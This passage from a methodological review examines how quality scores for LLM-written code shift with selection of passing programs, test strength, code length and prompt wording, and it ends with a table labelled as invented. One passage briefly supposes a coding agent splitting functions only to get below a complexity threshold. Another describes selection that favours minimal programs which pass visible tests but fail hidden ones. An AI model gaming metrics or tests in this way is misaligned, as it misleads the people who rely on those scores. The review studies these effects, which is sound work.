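Only weighting with the right information gives the exact answer in both cases. Lee bounds contain the true value in both cases without information about the algorithm, but they are too wide to support many conclusions.

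### All code and correct-only code on LiveCodeBench

Huang and colleagues published averages for all programs and for passing programs alone, so readers can see how much scoring only the passing ones changes the results. It changes almost nothing on easy tasks, where Qwen3-235B-A22B averages 5.18 Pylint warnings over all its programs and 5.19 over the passing ones. The differences are larger on hard tasks.

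| Language model, hard tasks | Warnings, all | Warnings, passing | Source lines, all | Source lines, passing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-Large | 7.96 | 10.23 | 25.72 | 32.31 |
| Grok-3-Mini (High) | 11.71 | 12.49 | 45.32 | 45.87 |
| o3 (High) | 9.55 | 9.71 | 36.64 | 35.90 |
| Claude-Opus-4 (Thinking) | 13.14 | 12.36 | 30.16 | 27.28 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 15.30 | 13.87 | 43.87 | 41.05 |
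| Gemini-2.5-Pro-06-05 | 18.22 | 15.96 | 46.25 | 38.72 |

When only passing programs are scored, Mistral-Large's average number of warnings rises by 29 per cent and Qwen3's falls by 9 per cent, which narrows the gap between them from 7.3 warnings to 3.6. Mistral-Large has the fewest warnings of the ten listed models when every program is scored, but o3 has the fewest among passing programs.

Excluding failures can raise or lower an average. Failed programs may be unfinished, and removing short, unfinished code raises the average. But the hard tasks a model solves are probably the less demanding ones, which need less code, and this lowers the average. Unfinished code may explain Mistral-Large's rise in warnings, since its passing programs are 26 per cent longer than its programs overall. However, warnings fell for seven of the ten models, and passing programs were shorter for eight of the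 ten. The idea that broken code is short and clean therefore doesn't describe most of these models on hard tasks.

Most of the change comes from length. Mistral-Large has 30.9 warnings per 100 source lines over all programs and 31.7 over passing ones, and Qwen3 has 34.9 and 33.8. Huang and colleagues advise reading the correct-only results alongside those for all code, because weaker models contribute few passing programs for hard tasks, which makes their correct-only averages less stable.

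Their complexity figures can't be compared in the same way. On easy tasks, Kimi-k1.6-IOI-high's average complexity is 8.94 over all programs and 4.02 over passing ones, although average length barely changes (10.16 and 10.12 source lines). If 5 per cent of the programs had failed, those failures would need an average complexity of about 102 in roughly 11 lines of code to produce this gap. It is much more likely that the researchers calculated complexity differently for the two sets.

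### When the ranking survives

Selection does not always change which model comes out ahead. Gong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSEffi-Bench*, measured a different kind of quality, the speed of working code. They gave 16 models 1,000 data-science tasks taken from questions on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Each correct program gets a score based on its running time, *t*:

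$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{\log t_{\text{slowest}} - \log t}{\log t_{\text{slowest}} - \log t_{\text{fastest}}}$$

The fastest and slowest times come from a pool of correct solutions to the same task, so the fastest program scores 100 per cent and the slowest scores zero. Gong and colleagues averaged these scores over the tasks each model solved, and again over all tasks, counting failures as zero. For six of the models, they also compared scores on the 131 tasks that all six solved.

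| Language model | Pass rate | Efficiency, solved tasks | Efficiency, failures as zero | Efficiency, 131 common tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40.2% | 73.6% | 29.6% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.9% | 71.7% | 48.0% | 73.5% |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | 61.3% | 69.2% | 42.4% | 70.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.7% | 65.0% | 37.5% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 50.5% | 56.8% | 28.7% | 58.5% |
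| Devstral-2-123B | 43.0% | 54.6% | 23.5% | 55.1% |

Kimi-K2.5 solves the fewest tasks of the six models but has the highest efficiency on the tasks it solves. It also leads on the tasks that all six solve, where the models stay in the same order. This suggests that its lead is not a selection effect from solving mainly tasks that are easy to do efficiently. Kimi is far behind GPT-5.4 when failures count as zero because that score, like a joint score, also depends on the pass rate.

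Comparing the models on the 131 common tasks rules out a different mix of tasks as the reason for Kimi's lead there. Gong and colleagues conclude that this rules out selection bias, but selection within tasks remains possible because each score rests on one attempt per task. Results on the 131 tasks are also weak evidence about the other 869. Kimi's lead also depends on how the results are summarised. When Gong and colleagues compared the six models in pairs and counted a win as running at least 10 per cent faster, GPT-5.4 won 42.9 per cent of its comparisons on average and Kimi won 39.5 per cent. Kimi lost slightly fewer, 23.1 per cent against 25.2 per cent for GPT-5.4.

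These data also provide a test of monotonicity. For more than two conditions, *Lee Bounds with a Continuous Treatment in Sample Selection* (2024) shows that, under a version of this assumption, the share of cases selected under every condition equals the lowest selection rate. The lowest pass rate here is Kimi's 40.2 per cent, so all six models should have solved about 402 tasks in common, but they solved only 131. If their successes had been unrelated, they would have solved about 21 in common. The models do tend to solve the same tasks, but not nearly consistently enough for Lee bounds to be safe in a comparison of all six.

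Efficiency studies have another selection problem, because a program can fail for being slow. In DSEffi-Bench, a program that takes more than five seconds on any test counts as a failure and is excluded from the correct-only score. Excluding the slowest programs makes a model's code look faster. The effect should be small here, because only 1.3 per cent of all programs failed for this reason.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *How Efficient is LLM-Generated Code?*, avoided the problem by testing correctness and efficiency separately. A program has to pass a set of small inputs to count as correct. If it then runs out of time on larger inputs, it stays in the results as correct code with a low efficiency score.

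### Weak tests change which programs pass

The examples so far treat every passing program as correct. But some faulty programs pass weak tests, so the strength of the tests affects which programs a correct-only comparison includes.

EvalPlus, a 2023 project, gave HumanEval's simple functions about 80 times as many tests, which caught errors that the original tests had missed. It generated new inputs with a language model and by altering existing ones, then used reference solutions to supply the expected outputs (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). But reference solutions can also be wrong. Qiu and colleagues wrote their own tests for 142 of the HumanEval tasks and found errors in 11 of the original reference solutions and 4 of the EvalPlus ones.

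The same weakness affects repairs to real projects. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified. A language model wrote tests for untested code near each repair. It also wrote incorrect repairs that still passed, and then tests to catch them. The 30 leading coding agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these (20 per cent) failed the new ones.

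Rejection rates differed between agents. The top agent, TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code, lost 21 per cent of its passing patches and fell to fifth place. The second-place agent, live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro, lost 16 per cent and rose to first. All 30 agents changed rank. Comparing only the patches that passed the original tests would therefore have included a larger share of faulty code for TRAE than for live-SWE-agent.

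Faulty code that passes its tests may well draw few warnings. In one task, a repair had to convert a database password to text before passing it on, but the original tests used only passwords that were already text. Twenty-five patches passed without the conversion. Of 100 rejected patches researchers read, 35 were incomplete fixes that handled only the main case. Like a stub, such code gives an analyser less to flag. If ten unfinished programs by model A for hard tasks passed weak tests, with 3 warnings each, A's average in the first example would fall from 6.0 to 5.6. *SWE-ABS* did not count warnings, so the size of this effect in real patches is unknown.

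Making tests stricter can introduce a different bias. A strict test can reject working code because it uses another error message or a different design. The surviving solutions then resemble the reference, and a quality score partly measures how closely each model imitates the reference's style. The researchers checked for this problem and found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks demanded details specific to the reference repair. They corrected these tests before reporting their results. When they excluded those 53 tasks, the tests still rejected 1,683 patches.

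Faults in the software that runs the tests also affect which solutions are scored. Wu and colleagues describe an audit called UTBoost, which repaired the program that reads SWE-bench's test logs. That repair alone changed the recorded result for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified.

A researcher can check how much a quality comparison depends on the tests without generating new code. Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests to a fixed set of patches can only shrink the accepted set or leave it unchanged. The researcher can therefore run a stronger test suite on the solutions that already passed, drop those that fail and recalculate the warnings. If the order of the models changes, inspecting the dropped solutions by hand should show whether the original tests were too weak or the new ones too strict.

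## Measuring changes that agents make to existing projects

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code by itself. Much of its work is on existing projects, so a static analyser run on the edited files reports warnings the agent introduced along with any that were already there. To separate them, a researcher has to run the analyser before and after the change. An agent can also remove warnings by deleting code.

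The researcher also has to decide which files to count. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents most often help with documentation, dependency management and testing, so leaving out tests and documentation ignores much of what they do. But counting every file can be worse, because updating one dependency may rewrite thousands of lines in a generated file.

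### One change, several rates

Suppose a project has 400 lines and 20 warnings. Two agents each add the same export option in one pull request (a set of changes submitted for review). Agent A copies an existing function and adapts the copy. Agent B extends the existing function and removes a duplicate of it.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines added | 100 | 10 |
| Lines deleted | 0 | 30 |
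| Warnings introduced | 4 | 2 |
| Warnings removed | 0 | 5 |
| Introduced per 100 changed lines | 4 | 5 |
| Introduced per 100 added lines | 4 | 20 |
| Introduced per pull request or resolved task | 4 | 2 |
| Warnings in the project afterwards | 24 | 17 |
| Project warnings per 100 lines afterwards | 4.8 | 4.5 |

Agent B leaves the project with fewer warnings than it started with. It looks worse per changed line because its refactoring touched few lines and the rate doesn't count the five warnings B removed. Warning density for the whole project is misleading in a different way, because it fell from 5.0 per 100 lines under both agents even though A added four warnings.

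Rates per pull request depend on how an agent divides its work. An agent could halve its rate by splitting the same change into two pull requests. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study at Microsoft, similarly warns that measuring output by merged pull requests rewards small, frequent ones. Commits, the saved steps that make up a project's history, also vary in size. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) sampled 41 commits by the agent OpenHands and 58 human commits from the same projects. The agent's commits added a median of 52 lines, compared with 28 for the human commits.

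Comparing changes that resolve the same task avoids this. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (2026) takes issues that developers have already closed, has an agent produce its own fix for each, and runs static analysers on both versions. It uses only commits from before 2021 so that the human fixes contain no AI-generated code. A rate per resolved task still needs tests to show which tasks the agent resolved, and it has the same selection problem as any score based only on passing solutions. That selection problem shrinks as agents approach a perfect pass rate. By September 2026 the leading system resolved 97 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, according to Kadam, though OpenAI had stopped using the benchmark because of contamination.

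### Issues in AI-authored commits

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) compared code before and after 302,579 commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin in 6,299 GitHub projects. They identified these commits from account names, email addresses and the co-author lines that tools add to commit messages. Two of the researchers checked 100 commits by hand and confirmed the label for 99, while the last was no longer available. The labels show that a tool took part, but not how much of the code it wrote. The method also misses AI work that leaves no trace in the metadata.

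For each changed file, Liu and colleagues ran Pylint, the JavaScript analyser ESLint or Semgrep on the old and new versions. They counted an issue as introduced if it was on a changed line and had no match in the old version, and as fixed if it had no match in the new version, whether or not its line had changed. This rule misses some side effects, such as an import that becomes unused when an agent deletes its last use, because the import's own line stays the same. Moving a function to another file probably causes its old warnings to be counted as both fixed and introduced.

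The denominator is the number of commits that change production code in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Liu and colleagues left out tests, documentation, generated files and third-party code, as well as commits that only delete lines. Deletion-only commits can't introduce an issue under the study's rule but may fix several, so excluding them makes the average commit look worse.

Liu and colleagues found that the commits introduced 484,366 issues, or 1.6 per commit. Only 9.1 per cent of commits introduced any, and those averaged 17.5 each, so the overall average does not describe a typical commit. The choice of rate also changes which tool looks worst. Gemini had the largest share of commits that introduced an issue (14.8 per cent), but Claude introduced more issues per commit (1.95 against 1.39). Neither rate adjusts for the size of the commits, and Liu and colleagues caution that people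 may use the tools for different work.

Counting only introduced issues would leave out the many issues that these commits fixed. They introduced 432,748 code smells but fixed 439,817. However, they introduced about 1.5 security issues for every one they fixed. Of the issues that Liu and colleagues could follow, 22.7 per cent were still in the latest version of the project. The rest include issues that disappeared because someone deleted or rewrote the file.

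The study has no human comparison group, because commits without an AI label may also contain AI-generated code. It therefore can't show whether AI-authored commits introduce more issues than human ones.

### Projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, compared whole projects instead of commits. They studied Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and found 806 GitHub projects that had added a Cursor configuration file between January 2024 and March 2025. They treated the date each project added the file as its adoption date. They compared these projects with 1,380 others that had not adopted Cursor but had the same main language and similar activity over the preceding months.

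The study uses difference-in-differences, which compares how much projects that adopted Cursor and projects that didn't changed over the same period. If warnings rose by 50 per cent in the adopting projects and by 20 per cent in the others, the estimated effect would be a 25 per cent increase (1.5 ÷ 1.2). This assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends without Cursor.

| Outcome | Main estimate | With project size held constant | Alternative estimator |
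| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | – | +53.6% |
| Warnings in the project | +30.3% | −1.1%, not significant | −10.5%, not significant |
| Cognitive Complexity of the project | +41.6% | +9.0% | −3.8%, not significant |

The projects added more code only in the first two months, while the increases in warnings and complexity lasted. Lines added is a count for a single month, whereas warnings and complexity are totals for the whole project, so the similar figures for added lines and warnings do not mean that the two grew at the same rate.

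He and colleagues fitted a separate regression that controlled for the project's total lines of code. The coefficients on size were about 0.85 for both warnings and complexity. If these are read as elasticities, a project would need to grow by about 37 per cent to gain 30 per cent more warnings. With size held constant, Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity still rose by 9 per cent, roughly a quarter of the original increase on a logarithmic scale. Most of the apparent decline in quality was therefore associated with larger projects. Size is a mediator here because adopting Cursor can make a project larger.

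He and colleagues also list lines of code among the covariates of their main model, so it is unclear whether the 30.3 per cent is the total effect. More importantly, the result for quality depends on the statistical method. The alternative estimator analyses each month's adopters separately, and many of those groups have fewer than 100 projects. It is therefore less precise, but its 95 per cent interval for warnings, about −30 to +14 per cent, still excludes the main estimate. He and colleagues advise caution about the quality results for this reason.

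*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applied the same design to agents that submit their own pull requests. In 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, lines added rose by 77 per cent, warnings by 18 per cent and complexity by 35 per cent. In 117 projects that already used an AI code editor, lines added did not change significantly but complexity still rose by 43 per cent, which suggests that extra code does not fully explain the rise in complexity. However, complexity in the second group was already unusually high two months before the agents arrived, so the agents may not have caused all of the rise.

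The averages also hide differences between projects. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data by whether each project had committed files with instructions or other configuration for its AI tools. Among projects where agents came first, complexity rose by 53 per cent without such files and 27 per cent with them. Teams that write these files may simply be more careful in general, and the paper presents the result as a hypothesis.

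Density can even make a project appear to improve when it has only grown. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) compared 74 Java projects that adopted agentic tools with 77 similar projects that did not. It counted architectural smells, which are problems in how the parts of a program depend on one another, such as circular dependencies between packages. After adoption, smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7 per cent. The number of smells hardly changed (+1.1 per cent, not significant), while lines of code grew by 12.8 per cent. The density fell because the projects got bigger, as it did for Agent A. Larsen and Moghaddam recommend reporting the raw count and the change in size alongside any density.

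### Agents that extend their own code

In an established project, developers have already made most of the design decisions. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) found that tests that start from developers' code overstate how well agents perform when they have to build on their own code.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with 36 Python problems divided into 196 checkpoints. The agent writes a program for the first checkpoint, then extends it for each later one. In one problem, it builds a search tool for Python files and must later add support for other languages and for searches based on code structure. At each checkpoint the agent receives the new requirements and its previous code, but not the earlier conversation or the tests.

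The benchmark has two quality measures. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. Each function gets a weight, called its mass:

$$\text{mass} = \text{cyclomatic complexity} \times \sqrt{\text{source lines}}$$

$$\text{erosion} = \frac{\text{mass of functions with complexity above 10}}{\text{mass of all functions}}$$

Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code:

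$$\text{verbosity} = \frac{\text{lines that are duplicated or match a pattern}}{\text{lines of code}}$$

A line that meets both conditions counts once. Both measures run from 0 to 1, so they don't rise just because a program has more functions of the same kind.

Erosion and verbosity can still depend on program size. Suppose a program has one 36-line function with a complexity of 10 and four 16-line functions with a complexity of 3. The large function has a mass of 60 and the small ones have a mass of 12 each. Erosion is zero because no function's complexity is above the threshold of 10. Adding one branch to the large function raises its complexity to 11 and the program's erosion to 0.58. Functions become more likely to cross the threshold as they grow longer. Verbosity may also rise with size, because a larger program has more pieces of code that could match one another.

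Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77 per cent of runs and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. The average number of highly complex functions grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding branches to its main function, which grew from 38 lines to 240 as its complexity rose from 13 to 92. Duplication grew by 96 per cent, but the density of matches to the wasteful patterns rose by only 0.3 per cent, so a study that measured only that density would have found almost no decline in quality.

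For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human-maintained Python projects, using up to 30 commits from each. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the latest versions of the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and verbosity averaged 0.19 in the human projects and 0.44 in the agents' code. They report that erosion grew five times faster per checkpoint in the agents' code. The growth comparison is weaker because an agent's checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small program, while the human steps run between randomly chosen commits in projects of up to two million lines.

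#### Failed checkpoints

The quality scores include code that fails tests. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed every test at only 14.8 per cent of checkpoints, so scoring only correct code would have left very little to measure. If an agent crashes partway through a problem, the remaining checkpoints count as failures for correctness but are left out of the quality averages because there is no code to score. Orlanski and colleagues scored 2,869 agent checkpoints. If these come from one run of each model, which would have 2,940 possible checkpoints in total, only about 2 per cent are missing.

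The main features worked at 64.6 per cent of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5 per cent at the end, so unfinished code became more common as the programs grew. The later quality scores may therefore understate how complex the finished programs would have been.

#### The effect of quality instructions

Orlanski and colleagues also gave three models a prompt that told them to avoid bad habits such as oversized functions, long chains of conditions and variables used only once. The table shows how the results with this prompt differed from those with the plain prompt.

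| Language model | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 to 0.42 | 0.46 to 0.31 | 11.2% to 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 to 0.28 | 0.33 to 0.24 | 10.7% to 9.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 to 0.21 | 0.32 to 0.21 | 14.8% to 9.2% |

With the instructions, the code started out cleaner, but in most cases it then worsened at about the same pace as without them. The exception was GPT-5.4, whose code improved from start to finish. The prompt names several of the faults that the two measures detect, so the lower scores partly reflect how well the models follow specific instructions. GPT-5.5 also passed 11 fewer checkpoints, so some of its code may be simpler because it does less.

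Feedback during the work may have a more lasting effect than instructions at the start. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (2026) gave agents reports on the complexity of their code as they worked. This lowered erosion on SlopCodeBench, and the benefit persisted when the benchmark cleared the agent's context between checkpoints. Agents edited 87 to 94 per cent of the functions that the reports flagged. But an agent that sees such reports can also change code just to get below the threshold. In the example above, splitting the large function into two with a complexity of 6 each would bring erosion back to zero, even if the code were no easier to maintain.

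Erosion is also a poor predictor of an agent's results at the next checkpoint. Orlanski and colleagues found a correlation of −0.02 between erosion and the next checkpoint's pass rate, and 0.17 with its cost. For lines of code, the correlations were −0.21 and 0.50. Longer programs may belong to harder problems, so the correlations aren't evidence that length itself lowers pass rates or raises cost. But erosion has not yet proved more useful than a line count for predicting how hard a program will be to extend.

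## What experiments find when prompts ask for better code

In SlopCodeBench, agents wrote cleaner code when the prompt told them which bad habits to avoid. A more general request for quality may not work as well. In October 2026, Kadam found that such a request increased the number of analyser findings when the model was called only once.

### One call with a quality instruction

Kadam compared ten techniques for improving generated code, giving each the same number of calls to the model (1, 4, 8 or 16 per task). The main experiment used Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and two of Google's Gemma 4 models. One technique only added an instruction naming the desired quality, such as maintainability.

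The maintainability tasks came from RACE and NoFunEval. Kadam kept the tasks' built-in quality requirements in the plain prompt, so the experiment measures the effect of asking for quality a second time. SonarQube counted the maintainability issues, using Pylint's findings as well as its own. The main results are given as issues per 1,000 source lines, and a supplement adds program length and issues per program.

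With one call, code written from the plain prompt had 21.4 to 29.2 issues per 1,000 lines, depending on the model. The instruction added 3.99 to 7.11 issues per 1,000 lines, an increase larger than the margin of error for all four models. The programs also became 9 to 14 per cent longer and had 0.26 to 0.39 more issues each.

Other measures changed little. Cognitive Complexity did not change detectably for any model. Claude Opus 5.5, which also judged readability and maintainability, gave higher scores to programs from two of the four models, by at most 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Scores from a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, did not confirm either difference.

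Longer code alone probably doesn't explain the extra issues, because issues increased faster than lines did. Even on the figures most favourable to that explanation, issues would have to grow roughly as the square of code length (a length elasticity of about 2). If the rest of each program had kept the same issues, the added lines would have had more than 40 issues per 1,000, well above the rate in the plain programs.

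The instruction may have led the model to write more input checks or helper functions, which could produce more findings per line even if the model wrote them as carefully as before. Kadam's experiment can't distinguish this from less careful coding, because it included no prompt for longer code alone and the published totals don't show which rules the extra lines broke.

The scores also cover every output, including programs that didn't work. Kadam acknowledges that short, broken programs could make a technique look better than it is. That can't explain why the instruction looked worse, but the instruction could have led the model to finish more programs, and the extra code would have brought extra issues. Kadam measured correctness on other benchmarks, so the results can't rule this out.

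### Four calls with the same instruction

With four calls, Kadam's system generates four programs, discards any that fail the example tests shown in the task, and keeps the one with the lowest weighted total of analyser findings. The table compares a single program from the plain prompt with the best of four from the quality instruction. The last column, calculated from the published figures, gives the length elasticity at which the instruction would have no effect at fixed length.

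| Language model | Source lines | Issues per program | Issues per 1,000 lines | Elasticity for no difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.2 to 36.1 | 0.67 to 0.72 | 21.4 to 20.0 | about 0.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 44.7 to 49.6 | 1.31 to 1.35 | 29.2 to 27.1 | about 0.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38.2 to 43.8 | 1.01 to 1.08 | 26.5 to 24.7 | about 0.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 39.2 to 45.4 | 1.13 to 1.29 | 28.9 to 28.4 | about 0.9 |

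For every model, issues per program rose and issues per line fell. The instruction looks slightly helpful if issues grow in proportion to code length, as those SonarQube found in o3's LiveCodeBench solutions did, but harmful if they grow much more slowly. However, all four decreases in issues per line are within the margin of error, so the instruction may have had no effect on that measure.

This comparison also favours the instruction by giving it three extra attempts. When the plain prompt gets four calls and the same selection, Claude Opus 5.5 averages 0.47 issues in 30.7 lines, compared with 0.72 issues in 36.1 lines with the instruction. The plain prompt yields fewer issues per program and per line on all four models. Length could explain the gap only if the elasticity were at least 1.9. Kadam concludes that the instruction's apparent benefit at larger budgets comes from choosing among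 several programs.

That selection can favour programs that do less. As the number of plain-prompt attempts rose from 1 to 16, Gemma 4 31B's pass rate on HumanEval+, the EvalPlus version of HumanEval, fell from 96.1 to 90.9 per cent. Kadam suggests that the system more often chose minimal programs that passed the example tests but failed the hidden ones.

### Detailed requirements on HumanEval

Pereira (2026), in *Does ISO-Grounded NFR Specification Improve LLM Code Generation?*, tested whether a detailed quality requirement works better than a one-line one. An NFR, or non-functional requirement, specifies how software behaves or is built rather than what it computes. The one-line requirement for code smells was "Avoid code smells in the implementation." The detailed versions listed constraints and acceptance criteria based on ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality,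 either as a paragraph or as JSON.

GPT-5.4 completed the 164 HumanEval tasks under ten wordings of each version. Pereira set the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0. The ten completions therefore show how much the code varies with the wording, but not how much it varies between runs of the same prompt.

Richer prompts can produce longer code, so Pereira divided the number of findings by the number of lines. One measure, unreadability density, is the number of Pylint convention findings per ten lines. It fell for all four requirements tested, in both detailed versions, and all eight differences were statistically significant.

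The next table compares the short version with the detailed paragraph, with densities converted to findings per 100 lines. Findings per program are estimates, equal to average density times average length. A prompt with no quality requirement produced programs averaging about 10.3 lines and 1.91 findings, or 18.5 findings per 100 lines.

| Requirement | Lines per program | Convention findings per 100 lines | Estimated findings per program |
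| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Performance | 16.7 to 18.8 | 8.8 to 6.9 | 1.47 to 1.30 |
| Error handling | 25.9 to 28.6 | 5.7 to 4.2 | 1.48 to 1.20 |
| Code smells | 17.4 to 22.4 | 6.7 to 5.3 | 1.16 to 1.19 |
| Readability | 18.7 to 19.1 | 6.0 to 5.5 | 1.12 to 1.05 |

For performance, error handling and readability, findings fell both per program and per line, so the improvement holds at fixed length for any elasticity of findings with respect to code length between zero and one. For code smells, the programs grew by 29 per cent and findings per program hardly changed, so the 21 per cent fall in findings per line comes almost entirely from the extra lines.

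Pereira argues that the improvements are not just a result of different lengths, because the findings are normalised by lines. This holds only if findings grow in proportion to lines. Programs average about one finding each, so a rule that applies once per file, such as the one requiring a file docstring, could account for most findings. One such finding in every program would add 5.8 findings per 100 lines at the shorter length and 4.5 at the longer one. That difference alone would produce nearly all of the fall in the rate of code smells, although the paper doesn't break the findings down by rule.

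Large percentage changes can also come from very few findings. When prompts included the code-smell requirement, the density of Pylint's refactor findings, which the study counts as smells, fell by 42 per cent. The number of findings across all 164 programs fell from roughly 5.4 to 4.0. The difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

The largest difference was between prompts with any quality requirement and prompts with none. Even the one-line performance requirement cut convention findings from about 1.91 to 1.47 per program, although the code became longer. Pereira treated the prompt without a requirement as background and did not test this difference for significance. The result is compatible with Kadam's, because the plain prompt in Kadam's experiment already asked for quality.

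The densities cover all 164 tasks, including failed solutions. This matters most for error handling, where the detailed paragraph lowered the pass rate on an extended set of tests from 81.0 to 76.0 per cent. Pereira suggests that the model added reasonable exceptions that conflicted with the tests' expected outputs. If so, scoring only the passing solutions might exclude some of the more careful programs.

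### Fewer smells and lower correctness

Pereira took the density measures and the use of ten wordings from *RobuNFR* (Lin, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which tests how consistently models respond to requirements about design, readability, reliability and performance. It varies the wording of the requirements and compares different versions of a model. It also compares stating the requirement at the start with asking the model to improve code it has already written.

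Pereira reports that adding a quality requirement in RobuNFR lowered the pass rate by up to 39 per cent and made results vary more between prompt wordings. Lin and colleagues also found that when a newer version of a model improved on one measure, such as code smells, it often got worse on another, such as correctness. A lower density of code smells could therefore mean that the newer version wrote cleaner code or that it left more programs unfinished.

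CodePromptEval compares prompting techniques. According to Kadam's review, telling the model to act as someone who follows good practices for maintainability led to fewer Pylint smells, lower complexity and slightly lower correctness. Prompts with worked examples or a function signature raised correctness but added smells. The review gives the direction of these changes but no program lengths, so we can't tell from it whether the maintainability persona made the code cleaner or just shorter.

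A slight drop in correctness could account for a large drop in smells only if the broken programs had far fewer smells than the rest. Comparing the persona and plain prompts on tasks solved with both would help to check this. Of the 113 studies of prompting in Kadam's review, 34 did not measure correctness at all.

### Which findings hold under each measure

The next table applies the same checks to the two experiments that give enough detail. "Fixed length" assumes an elasticity between zero and one.

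| Finding | Per program | Per line | At fixed length | On commonly solved tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kadam, one call: the instruction increases issues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
| Kadam, four calls against one plain call: the instruction reduces issues | No, they rise | Yes, but within the margin of error | Depends on the elasticity | Not reported |
| Kadam, four calls each: the instruction leaves more issues than the plain prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not reported |
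| Pereira, detailed paragraph on performance, error handling or readability: fewer convention findings | Yes, estimated | Yes | Yes, estimated | Not reported |
| Pereira, detailed paragraph on code smells: fewer convention findings | No, almost unchanged | Yes | Depends on the elasticity | Not reported |

If a prompt still improves measured quality when code length is held fixed, that means only that the amount of code doesn't explain the improvement. The prompt may still have changed what kind of code the model wrote.

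### Testing whether a cue changes care

To test whether the sentence "This code will go into our production system" makes a model more careful, a researcher should add a neutral sentence to the comparison prompt, such as "This task is the third in a series," because any added text might change the code. In *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same tasks in five languages. Prompts in languages other than English often produced simpler code with more style warnings, although only the language of the prompts had changed.

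The experiment also needs a length-only control, a prompt that asks for longer code without mentioning quality. The researcher can run the production cue, record the average program length in lines for each task, and then ask for that many lines in the control. If the two prompts produce equally long programs but different quality scores, length can't explain the difference.

The control doesn't guarantee the same kind of extra code. A model asked for 50 lines might spread out its statements, while one told the code is for production might add input checks. The main quality measure should therefore be how reliably the model handles a particular operation. For tasks that involve files, this could be the share of opened files that the program might fail to close. In Python, a `with` block closes a file even if an error occurs, and a parser can count the files opened inside and outside such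 blocks.

The researcher should choose this measure before seeing any results, because with dozens of rules available, some will probably improve by chance. Totals can also hide changes in the type of fault. Kadam's review describes security prompts that replaced one kind of weakness with another, or severe findings with mild ones.

Experiments also need several programs per task for each prompt. In Kadam's experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.0, 73.9 and 79.6 per cent in three runs of the same plain prompt on the security benchmark CWEval. A researcher who ran each prompt once could easily mistake a difference that large for an effect of the cue. Testing several wordings of the cue is also useful, since an effect might depend on a single phrase.

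Generating extra programs per task doesn't substitute for testing on more tasks. In Kadam's experiment, the margin of error was about 3 points for the share of programs with a maintainability issue, measured on 470 tasks, but 5 to 9 points for CWEval, which has only 119 tasks.

If a researcher tries many cues and keeps the one with the best Pylint score, Pylint is no longer a fair test of that cue. The final comparison needs new tasks and an analyser that wasn't used to choose the cue. Kadam found a similar problem with a technique that repeatedly sends analyser findings back to the model. Compared with choosing the best of four programs, the technique roughly halved maintainability issues per line, but the Claude judge rated the resulting code lower for all four models.

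Every quality score should appear beside the pass rate and average length, with scores and lengths given both for all programs and for passing programs alone. The main comparison is between the production cue and the length-only control. A regression that includes length can serve as a secondary check. If the pass rates differ, so can Lee bounds or a comparison limited to tasks solved under both prompts.

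### An invented result

The figures below are invented. They assume 400 tasks that involve files, ten programs per task under each prompt, and an average of two opened files per program. The review cue is "A senior engineer will review this code." The margin of error for a difference between two percentages is 3 points.

| | Plain prompt | Length-only control | Production cue | Review cue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
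| Source lines | 40 | 52 | 52 | 44 |
| Pass rate | 70% | 69% | 71% | 58% |
| Warnings per program | 10.0 | 11.6 | 11.4 | 9.0 |
| Warnings per 100 lines | 25.0 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 20.5 |
| Files that might stay open, all programs | 20% | 20% | 12% | 13% |
| Files that might stay open, passing programs | 20% | 20% | 12% | 18% |

In the length-only control, where the model was told only to write more lines, programs had 16 per cent more warnings each than under the plain prompt, but 11 per cent fewer per line. The model handled files exactly as before, so neither change reflects a difference in care.

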